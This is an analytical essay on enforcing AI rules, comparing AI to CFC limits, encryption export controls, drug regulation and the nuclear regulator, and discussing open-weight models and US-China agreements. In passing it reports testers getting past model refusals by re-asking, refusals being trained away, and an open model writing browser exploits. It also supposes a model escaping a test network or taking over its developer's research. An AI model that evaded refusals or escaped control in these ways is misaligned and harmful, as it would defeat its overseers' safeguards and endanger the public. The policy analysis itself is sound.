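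In 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Only a rule could create that market. Historians still dispute DuPont's motives. Some emphasise expected profits, while others point to growing scientific evidence and the risk that the United States would act alone and leave European producers free to sell. An international limit would help with all of these concerns.

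The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, at first required them to halve CFC use. The next year DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, and later amendments to the treaty turned the cut into a ban. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for poorer members to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined. By the United Nations' count, members have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls.

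Even so, companies shifted some of the treaty's minor terms in their favor. DuPont and other producers argued for allowing long use of HCFCs, transitional substitutes that still damage the ozone layer, though less than the chemicals they replaced. Many of the later substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce only in 2016.

Some manufacturers also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers told undercover investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier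 level.

The factories that broke the rule were small ones that saved money by using the old chemical, not the large producers that had learned to sell the new ones. DuPont's support for the rule did not stop them. Scientists caught them because CFC-11 drifts through the air to instruments that no factory controls. AI has no equivalent, since a dangerous training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure.

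### When a powerful supporter helps

The airlines profited from their rule as long as it kept competitors out. DuPont, by contrast, could sell its substitutes only if the limit on CFCs was binding and its rivals also obeyed it, so it had a reason to want enforcement. This is close to peer enforcement, and it suggests asking how a company would profit from an AI rule before deciding how much weight to give its support.

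A developer that already tests carefully could be in DuPont's position, because a testing rule would impose the same expense on careless rivals. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, when it was already publishing much of what the law would require. Its support helped the bill, but a company gives up little by endorsing what it already does, so rules of this kind tend to be easy to pass and to change the least. Whether a company still supports a rule when the terms get tighter is a better test. DuPont moved from a limit to a complete phase-out within two years. Anthropic did less well with its own federal bill, which Hashim judged much weaker than one already on offer.

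Industry support can also come with conditions. The Senate draft from September offered AI companies an override of state laws in return for a federal power to block models and, as Stan reported, a duty of care. That could be a good exchange if federal officials used their new power, but if they did not, the companies would be free of the state laws and subject only to an unenforced federal one. A bill like this needs to be judged as a whole, and legislators could delay the override until the federal standards were in force.

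Officials can use a company's knowledge without letting the company make the decision. The companies drafting a severity scale for safeguard bypasses probably understand the subject better than anyone in government. They could reasonably design the scale if outside researchers can test it and newcomers can use it on the same terms. But the government should choose the score at which a model has to come off the market.

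## What can be enforced against downloadable models and foreign developers?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and on general tests they are about three months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The best chance to control an open-weight model is before its release, and China holds that power over the leading ones.

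### After the download

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these measures all depend on controlling access, so a developer permanently loses them by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but users can easily train the refusals away, and often they don't need to. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

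Developers can remove some dangerous abilities before release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes how Moonshot had removed security-related material from the training data. In Moonshot's test, a version trained without this filtering could write working attacks for 90.5 per cent of the recently disclosed software flaws, and the released version could do so for 81 per cent. The failure rate doubled, but the model can still attack most of the flaws. It had learned much of this ability from ordinary programming data, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at programming.

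Moonshot offered the model through its own service for about 12 days before publishing the weights. A government could require a longer interval so that outsiders could test the model while the developer could still withdraw it. This would be one of the easier rules to check, since everyone can see when weights are published.

Even after release, the largest models are difficult to run. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, they fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 H100s. Most users will therefore go through a hosting company, which a government can regulate. But a criminal could rent 18 chips for a few hours without attracting attention, and the need for large machines is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier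 models within a year.

Hosting rules also face powerful opponents. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a fight in Washington over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Microsoft is one of the cloud providers that would have to carry out such restrictions.

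Italy has shown how little a national ban achieves. In January 2025 its privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no Italian office.

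That leaves punishing harmful use. Hacking is a crime whichever tool the hacker uses, but police lose a source of evidence when the model runs on a private machine, because no provider keeps a log. Physical bottlenecks can also help in some areas. For example, someone who uses a model to design a virus still has to obtain the DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers.

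### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out.

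The gap is wider in hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. In July, AISI found a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

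Differences between the tests explain part of this spread. Open-weight models seem to fall further behind on long attacks, which require planning over many steps, than on short tasks. The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 sets of tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Some developers may train their models to do well on the public tests, or the questions may end up in the training data by accident.

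A lag in days can also exaggerate the difference in ability, because a model released two months ago may still be one of the best. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on its main index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the most capable models are probably further ahead than these figures show.

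### What a few months can buy

The gap limits what a rule that binds only closed models can achieve. Suppose the law makes American companies test each new model for 90 days before release, while open-weight developers can publish whenever they like. If the open-weight developers make progress independently, the three-month gap closes, and the public gets an equally capable but untested Chinese model at about the same time as the tested American one. If they depend on learning from American models, the delay holds them back too, which Lifland and colleagues expect to happen to some extent. The outcome is probably in between, and the rule would still keep the best hacking abilities from most people for a few months.

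The main use of that time is to repair software. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find flaws before attackers have open models of similar ability. Anthropic had the same aim when it first limited Mythos to selected organisations. But some organisations are slow to update their software, and Epoch AI found that attackers may be able to act before a fix even reaches users. GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

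Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An attacker with little money could therefore try many more targets with an open-weight model.

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments can no longer keep such hacking abilities from malicious users. This is true of the abilities open-weight models already have. But Mythos was a large jump in hacking ability, and AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models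 would repeat that jump as quickly.

The delay before a similar model becomes downloadable matters less for other risks. A closed model could escape from a test network or take over its developer's research before any open-weight model could, and the accident would happen inside the company with the most compute. Rules on internal testing and security therefore keep most of their value even if a similar model becomes downloadable three months later. Companies can still complain that these rules drive customers to unregulated Chinese models, and that complaint becomes more persuasive as the gap between those models and their own narrows.

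### What does China enforce?

China's government has shown that it can overpower a large technology company. In November 2020 it halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the world's largest, two days before it was due. The following April it fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and neither company publicly resisted.

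China's main AI rules concern what the public sees. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before opening to the Chinese public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had done so. Guidance from the national standards committee lists 31 risks to check, including forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, covering political content, violent content and discrimination, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The guidance requires no comparable test of whether the model could run a cyberattack or evade its developer's control.

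Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms have to look for these labels and warn users about suspected AI content. Officials do punish violations. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, the internet regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 items of content. The regulator's own figures don't show how many violations it missed, but they are far larger than any in the American or European record on AI.

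The registration rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only to foreigners. Chinese developers therefore don't have to pass this assessment for the internal use that most worries American safety researchers. A national framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and help with making weapons, but it is advisory.

This began to change on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), also required companies to register before exporting any of them, with immediate effect. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear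 China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold.

In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's commerce ministry cites the risk that AI technology spreads or escapes control, and says AI must always remain under human control. But in the same document it promises automatic licences, almost as soon as they apply, to companies that publish AI technology openly. Companies need no licence to offer a restricted model through an app or a paid connection.

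The registration form suggests that the ministry is collecting trade information more than testing for danger. It mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the value of the deal. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download can hardly name a recipient. According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process within a week, which left little time for a serious safety test.

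Chinese officials have reasons to keep models open. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investment and talent, and help companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to these models' success but might not continue. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 that month. Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, was surprised the government still allowed it.

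Webster doubts that fear of dissent would end the open releases, because the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself is more likely to do so. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the October proposal is a sign that China could cut off the supply, even though it isn't doing so now.

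China therefore has the power to enforce rules against catastrophic risks, but so far has used it mainly to control content. Adding a test of hacking or biology capabilities to the existing registration process would require little new administration. Company resistance matters less than in the United States. The obstacle is that the government itself wants to spread Chinese AI, as do local officials and state investors.

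### When encryption was a weapon

The US government has tried before to restrict software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad. The Justice Department investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Saunders recounts that MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally export even though the same code on a disk needed a licence.

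Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government, under pressure from the courts, loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the courts never settled the question.

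Much of the remaining pressure to loosen export controls came from software companies. For years they had sold foreigners weakened products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days, using computers at his research institute and two universities. Customers could buy better products elsewhere, and a 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales because of controls on technology that was already available abroad. Some banks, privacy campaigners and members of Congress supported them. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. From January 2000 companies could sell ordinary encryption products to most countries after a single review, and people could publish source code if they notified the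 government.

The controls held back Microsoft and Netscape, which had offices, sales and export licences to lose, but failed to stop Zimmermann's program. This partial enforcement delayed strong encryption in ordinary products abroad for most of a decade. It also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which let attackers read supposedly secure traffic.

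The comparison with AI works well for a model that is already public. Its weights are a file, and a ban cannot retrieve them any more than it could retrieve PGP. American export law has largely reflected this. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 required licences for the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the judgement of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the whole rule four months later.

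The comparison with PGP does not hold before a model is released. Zimmermann wrote PGP on his own with an ordinary computer, so the government had no supplier to cut off. The few companies that can train a frontier model depend on scarce chips, so they are far more like Microsoft than like Zimmermann. Export controls on chips can slow these companies down, even if some chips are smuggled. Saunders adds that no court has treated model weights as protected speech, so an American rule against publishing them might survive a challenge that a rule on source code would not.

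A second difference is that foreign AI companies fall behind when they lack chips, even though they read the published research. In the 1990s, foreign companies could match American encryption by reading such research. An American limit on closed models would therefore hurt American developers less than the encryption rules did, as long as the chip controls held. If China catches up completely, American companies will have the same argument that won against the encryption rules in 1999.

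### Could the United States and China make an agreement hold?

Khan's question also applies to an international agreement, but there is no government above the parties to help enforce it. The United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council, so neither has to fear punishment from the Council. The agreement would last only if both countries judged keeping it better than breaking it.

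The United States and China can each hurt the other, as they did in 2025 by restricting exports of chips and rare earths. Both stepped back within months, which suggests that neither can easily sustain a long dispute. Other states matter mainly as suppliers. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined the agreement, a third country could not easily build a frontier model in defiance of it, because it would have nowhere to buy the chips.

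The next problem is detecting cheating. The table below gives our inferences about how hard that would be under each of five possible limits, and which country would give up more.

| What the agreement limits | How the other side could check | Who gives up more at first |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights above an agreed level of danger | Releases are public, and anyone can test the model | China, whose companies rely on open releases |
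| Building very large data centres | Satellite images and electricity supply | The United States, which has far more compute |
| Compute used in one training run | Inspectors, or monitoring built into chips | The United States |
| What a model can do | Tests inside the company, which it might manipulate | The United States, which would reach the limit first |
| Using AI to carry out AI research | Logs and resident inspectors | The United States, as far as outsiders can tell |

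Arms control suggests that rules are easier to enforce when they cover things inspectors can find and count. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons that provided for no routine inspections, then secretly built the largest known programme to make them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles it covered. Missiles are large and countable, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like any other laboratory. Data centres are also relatively easy to find and count, but a better training algorithm is hard to detect and can't be seen by satellite.

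Inspection may not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose both countries stop at an agreed level and one secretly continues. If the other finds out after three months and needs another month to restart its own training, the cheating country gains a four-month lead. That is close to the gap between open and closed models today, and it may be too small to justify the risk of losing the agreement. If detection takes two years, cheating looks far more attractive. The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI improves, and four months could be decisive if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

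An AI agreement would give the United States an answer to the objection that China would overtake it, which has defeated almost every proposal to slow down. The United States would also have fewer powerful open-weight models to defend against. China would gain some protection from a rival with about seven times as much AI compute. China's commerce ministry says it wants talks with other countries on AI that spreads or escapes control. It also promises easier access to Chinese technology for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Restricting trade with non-members helped the Montreal Protocol attract more countries, and offering access to technology could do the same for an AI agreement.

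But a freeze would leave China permanently second, so its leaders would probably ask for more chips in return. Members of Congress who think the export controls are already too weak would oppose that trade. A compute cap low enough to let China catch up would instead hurt American companies and their investors most. The United States is also a difficult partner for a long agreement. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and a president can cancel a predecessor's executive agreements, much as Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule.

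Presidents Biden and Xi took one small step in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, and neither can check whether the other complies. It is therefore little evidence of whether an agreement would last if it required them to give up something they wanted.

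A limit on publishing dangerous weights looks more feasible than a general slowdown. Both governments have reason to keep a model that can attack hospitals or power grids away from criminals, who could use it against either country. A breach would be public within hours, and each government can punish its own developers. The governments would still have to agree on how to test whether a model is dangerous, and neither could prevent a thief from publishing a stolen model.

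The limit would mainly hurt Chinese companies, which would lose some of their foreign users unless they had enough chips to serve them directly. The United States could offer those chips through licensed data centres outside China, where it would keep some power to cut off access. It would also have to apply the limit to American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, and the companies that signed the letter defending open models would oppose that.

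## What has shifted power from an industry to its regulators?

The balance of power between an industry and its regulators can change over decades. In 1935 American drug makers could weaken almost any bill that threatened them, but by 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could force a large company to withdraw a profitable antibiotic. Disasters that turned the public against the industry contributed to this change, though less than many people think. The American nuclear regulator became independent without a disaster.

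### The drug bill that stalled for five years

A 1906 law let the FDA act against some bad medicines after they went on sale, but did not require companies to test them first. In spring 1933, FDA officials and a few outside lawyers drafted a much stricter replacement. Cavers, one of the lawyers, described in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* how opponents spent the next five years weakening it.

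| Opponent | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of patent medicines | Limits on the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once | A 44–29 win in the Senate in 1935, which later drafts partly reversed |
| Newspaper and magazine publishers | No official quality grades for food, which would have made brand advertising less valuable | The sponsor dropped multiple grades in 1934 |
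| Federal Trade Commission | To remain the only agency policing advertising | A 190–70 win in the House in 1936, and a law in its favour in March 1938 |
| Apple growers | More power for courts to overturn limits on pesticide residue | Part of what they wanted, in a softened form |

Few of these opponents tried to kill the bill outright. Cavers thought they feared looking as if they could not afford regulation, so they aimed for a law that would satisfy the public and change little. The public hardly noticed the bill, which the New York Times put on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. National women's organisations did most to defend it. The group Consumers' Research attacked it as too weak, which discouraged liberals who might have helped to stop further cuts.

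In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of a new anti-infection drug under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. The solvent was poisonous. The company had checked the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance, but not its safety. Cavers counted at least 73 deaths, while the FDA now says more than 100. The agency could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and the product contained none.

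Congress responded to the deaths by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. None of the earlier drafts had contained this rule, and Cavers doubted that they would have prevented the deaths. The FDA says that the public outcry also pushed the rest of the bill through. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) more cautiously says that the deaths hastened a law whose main disputes were mostly over. The dates support an even narrower view, since the Federal Trade Commission won its fight over advertising five months after the deaths, and the apple growers were still winning votes in June 1938. The disaster led to one powerful rule that opponents had little time to organise against, but it did not defeat them on the issues they already cared about.

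### Thalidomide rescued part of a bill

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959. His 1961 bill would have weakened drug patents to lower prices and given the FDA more control over drug testing. The industry opposed it, along with the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian.

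The White House had other priorities. In the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), Cohen, who managed health legislation for President Kennedy, recalled that drug patents had been "problem number 37". When Kennedy later asked him to work out a deal with Kefauver, Cohen replied that it would not win a single extra vote. He negotiated without Kefauver, meeting the drug companies' lawyer and an aide to the Republican senators, because he saw no point in bargaining with senators who would consult the industry anyway. The historian interviewing him thought the resulting amendments had "really sort of gutted the bill".

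In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, found the safety evidence inadequate and returned the application. She withheld approval for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 children worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where some women had taken it in loosely supervised trials or obtained it abroad.

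Thalidomide became a political issue in the United States only after Kefauver's staff publicized it. Early news reports in 1962 attracted little attention, but in July the staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which ran it on the front page. Within weeks Kennedy sent the Senate seven amendments that tightened the bill again, and both houses passed it unanimously.

The final law made companies prove that a drug worked, opened more of their records to inspectors, and gave the FDA control over prescription drug advertising, part of the authority it had lost in 1938. It did little about prices, Kefauver's original concern. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of the provisions on price competition had been dropped. Cohen had read the history of the 1938 law and asked himself which missing provision would have made a difference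 decades later. He chose rules on good manufacturing practice and used the opportunity to get them into the new law.

The shift in power lasted. The FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had allowed on sale between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 ineffective. Upjohn went to court to keep its antibiotic Panalba on the market and lost in 1970. Stricter control also had drawbacks. The drug makers' association had warned in 1962 that delays could kill patients, in testimony collected by the Cry Wolf Project. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, although other researchers think part of the fall had different causes.

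### How the nuclear regulator became independent

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Its regulators could not keep up when utilities began to order many more reactors, and much larger ones. A history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while their caseload grew by about 600 per cent. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as many cases. The average time to get a construction permit rose from one year to over 18 months.

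By the early 1970s, critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission too lenient and utilities thought it too slow, so both had reason to want a separate regulator. Long public hearings on emergency cooling systems damaged the agency further, because some of the government's own reactor experts doubted the systems would work.

The energy crisis was the immediate cause of the reform. In June 1973 President Nixon proposed merging the AEC's laboratories with other energy research, which would leave its regulators in an agency of their own. After the Arab oil embargo that autumn, he asked Congress to deal with this part of his plan first. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called separating regulation from promotion an "additional purpose" of the bill. The House approved the final version by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview, a database of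 congressional votes. A bill that only threatened the industry, and did nothing about energy supply, would probably have met more resistance.

Nuclear safety enforcement in the United States changed more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 than after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was split from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in January 1975. The NRC opened with the AEC's regulatory staff, and it is hard to show that independence alone made them stricter. In March 1979 the NRC did order five reactors to shut because of an error in their earthquake calculations, which was expensive for their owners. Two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC. The law limited the operator's fine to $155,000. Congress raised the maximum in 1980 to $100,000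 a day for each violation, and the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant.

The accident also produced a rare case of peer enforcement. Utilities realised that one careless owner could turn the public against all of them, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. After the NRC closed a Philadelphia Electric plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute pressed the board to change the company's management, and its top executives left. The NRC backed the institute and could close a plant whose owner ignored the other utilities.

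Independence may have mattered most to the survival of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the NRC outlasted efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

### When a disaster changes little

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But studying only the laws that passed shows that most followed a disaster, not how often disasters lead to laws. Suppose eight of the ten major safety laws passed in a given period followed a disaster, but there were 200 comparable disasters in that period. Only 4 per cent of the disasters would then have produced a law.

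Even in the drug industry, disasters have not always led to stronger regulation. In 1930 an adulterated ginger extract, which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, partly paralysed tens of thousands of Americans. It harmed far more people than Elixir Sulfanilamide did, yet Congress did not change the drug law. Most of the victims were poor, many people blamed them for drinking, and no reform bill was pending.

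Even when a bill is ready before a disaster, it may not become law. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The House already had a bill to reorganise the agency that oversaw drilling, and passed an expanded version in July, but the Senate never voted on it. The Obama administration split the agency, which had both promoted and policed drilling, and in 2016 issued stricter rules for wells, which the Trump administration loosened in 2019. BP was isolated after the spill, but oil companies and senators from oil states still resisted a plan to remove the limit on liability for spills.

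| | Drugs, 1938 | Drugs, 1962 | Nuclear power, 1974 | Offshore oil, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes | Yes, mostly abroad | No, but an energy crisis | Yes |
| Bill ready beforehand | Yes, without the key rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Industry divided | Somewhat | Little | Little, but it had reason to accept a split | Over BP, not over liability |
| Capable agency | Yes, though short of powers | Yes | Overloaded | No |
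| Organised critics of the industry | Women's organisations | Kefauver and his staff | Scientists and local campaigners | Environmental groups |
| Lasting new law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |

Four cases cannot show which cause matters most. They do suggest that a disaster briefly makes it politically risky to oppose regulation, and that the outcome then depends on what others have prepared. In both drug cases, an expert agency could explain what had gone wrong, and a sponsor in Congress could add the remedy to a bill already moving. Divisions within an industry seem to matter less than they first appear to. Cavers noted that some companies would have gained from stricter rules on their competitors, but their fear of new burdens outweighed that gain. A careful AI developer may weigh stricter rules the same way.

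### Has power shifted over AI?

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a visible failure, but it left no injured people for voters to picture. It resembles thalidomide in the United States, a near miss that mattered politically only because others told the story well. AI's critics are better prepared than Kefauver was, with three bills in Congress. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues see as a remarkable change in what politicians will accept.

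Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, but President Trump can still veto their bills. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. They still need six Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats, according to *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026).

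A majority can do more through investigations, which don't need the president's signature. From January, Democrats will run the committees, which can subpoena documents and question executives under oath. They will also write the first drafts of spending bills, and could put money for AI testing into one that the president needs. Kefauver's hearings took more than two years to produce a bill that could pass, but they gave him staff and evidence he could use when thalidomide became news.

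Polls show public support for regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a new poll by their publication, Transformer, wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Politicians in both parties have noticed. Writing in Transformer, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and the Democrat Lori Trahan argued that her party could not wait until 2028.

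Polls measure what people prefer, but they are weak evidence of what people will punish a politician for ignoring. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks for gun buyers after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in 2012. A few months later, wider checks still failed in the Senate because 54 votes were not enough to pass them. News From The States' *Following midterm landslide, Democrats pressed by supporters to deliver on promises* (2026) lists lower prices, affordable health care and an end to the war in the Middle East, but not AI, as what Democrats thought voters wanted.

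Nvidia faces hostility from both parties. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, accused its chief executive of "very willful blindness" over chips reaching China, and Democrats were just as harsh. This hostility could well lead to tighter export controls, but it is weaker support for rules on American models, because a legislator who wants to keep chips from China may also want American developers to move as fast as possible.

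AI companies disagree about regulation more openly than drug makers did in 1962, and their leaders have funded campaigns on opposite sides. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", although Brockman helps fund the network that wants light regulation. Their support could make a law easier to pass, but it is unclear whether they would support a bill that lets an official delay one of their own models.

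### Small agencies and growing companies

Government expertise is the weakest of the five causes in AI. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American testing institute that later became CAISI. OpenAI plans to spend more than that on compute every two hours in 2026. Britain's AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and it has become one of the best public sources on what models can do. But it has no legal power to stop a release, whereas Kelsey had both the expertise to doubt thalidomide and the legal power to keep it off the market.

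The three bills could repeat the AEC's overload. A law that gave CAISI several new duties without many more staff would produce either slow reviews, which would turn companies and their customers against it, or superficial ones. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Congress abandoned a similar arrangement in 1974. An independent commission would take longer to set up, but a commerce secretary could not order it to hurry an approval.

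Meanwhile, the companies are becoming harder to confront. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the country's dependence on this investment, because much of the equipment was imported and the money might otherwise have been spent on something else. Even so, a president deciding whether to halt a large training programme would have to consider the effect on jobs and share prices.

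Governments also depend on AI companies for defence. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* predicted that the state would press AI companies harder to serve national security. The Pentagon can use its contracts to demand safeguards, but it has a reason to protect its suppliers. Replacing one takes months, as replacing Anthropic did.

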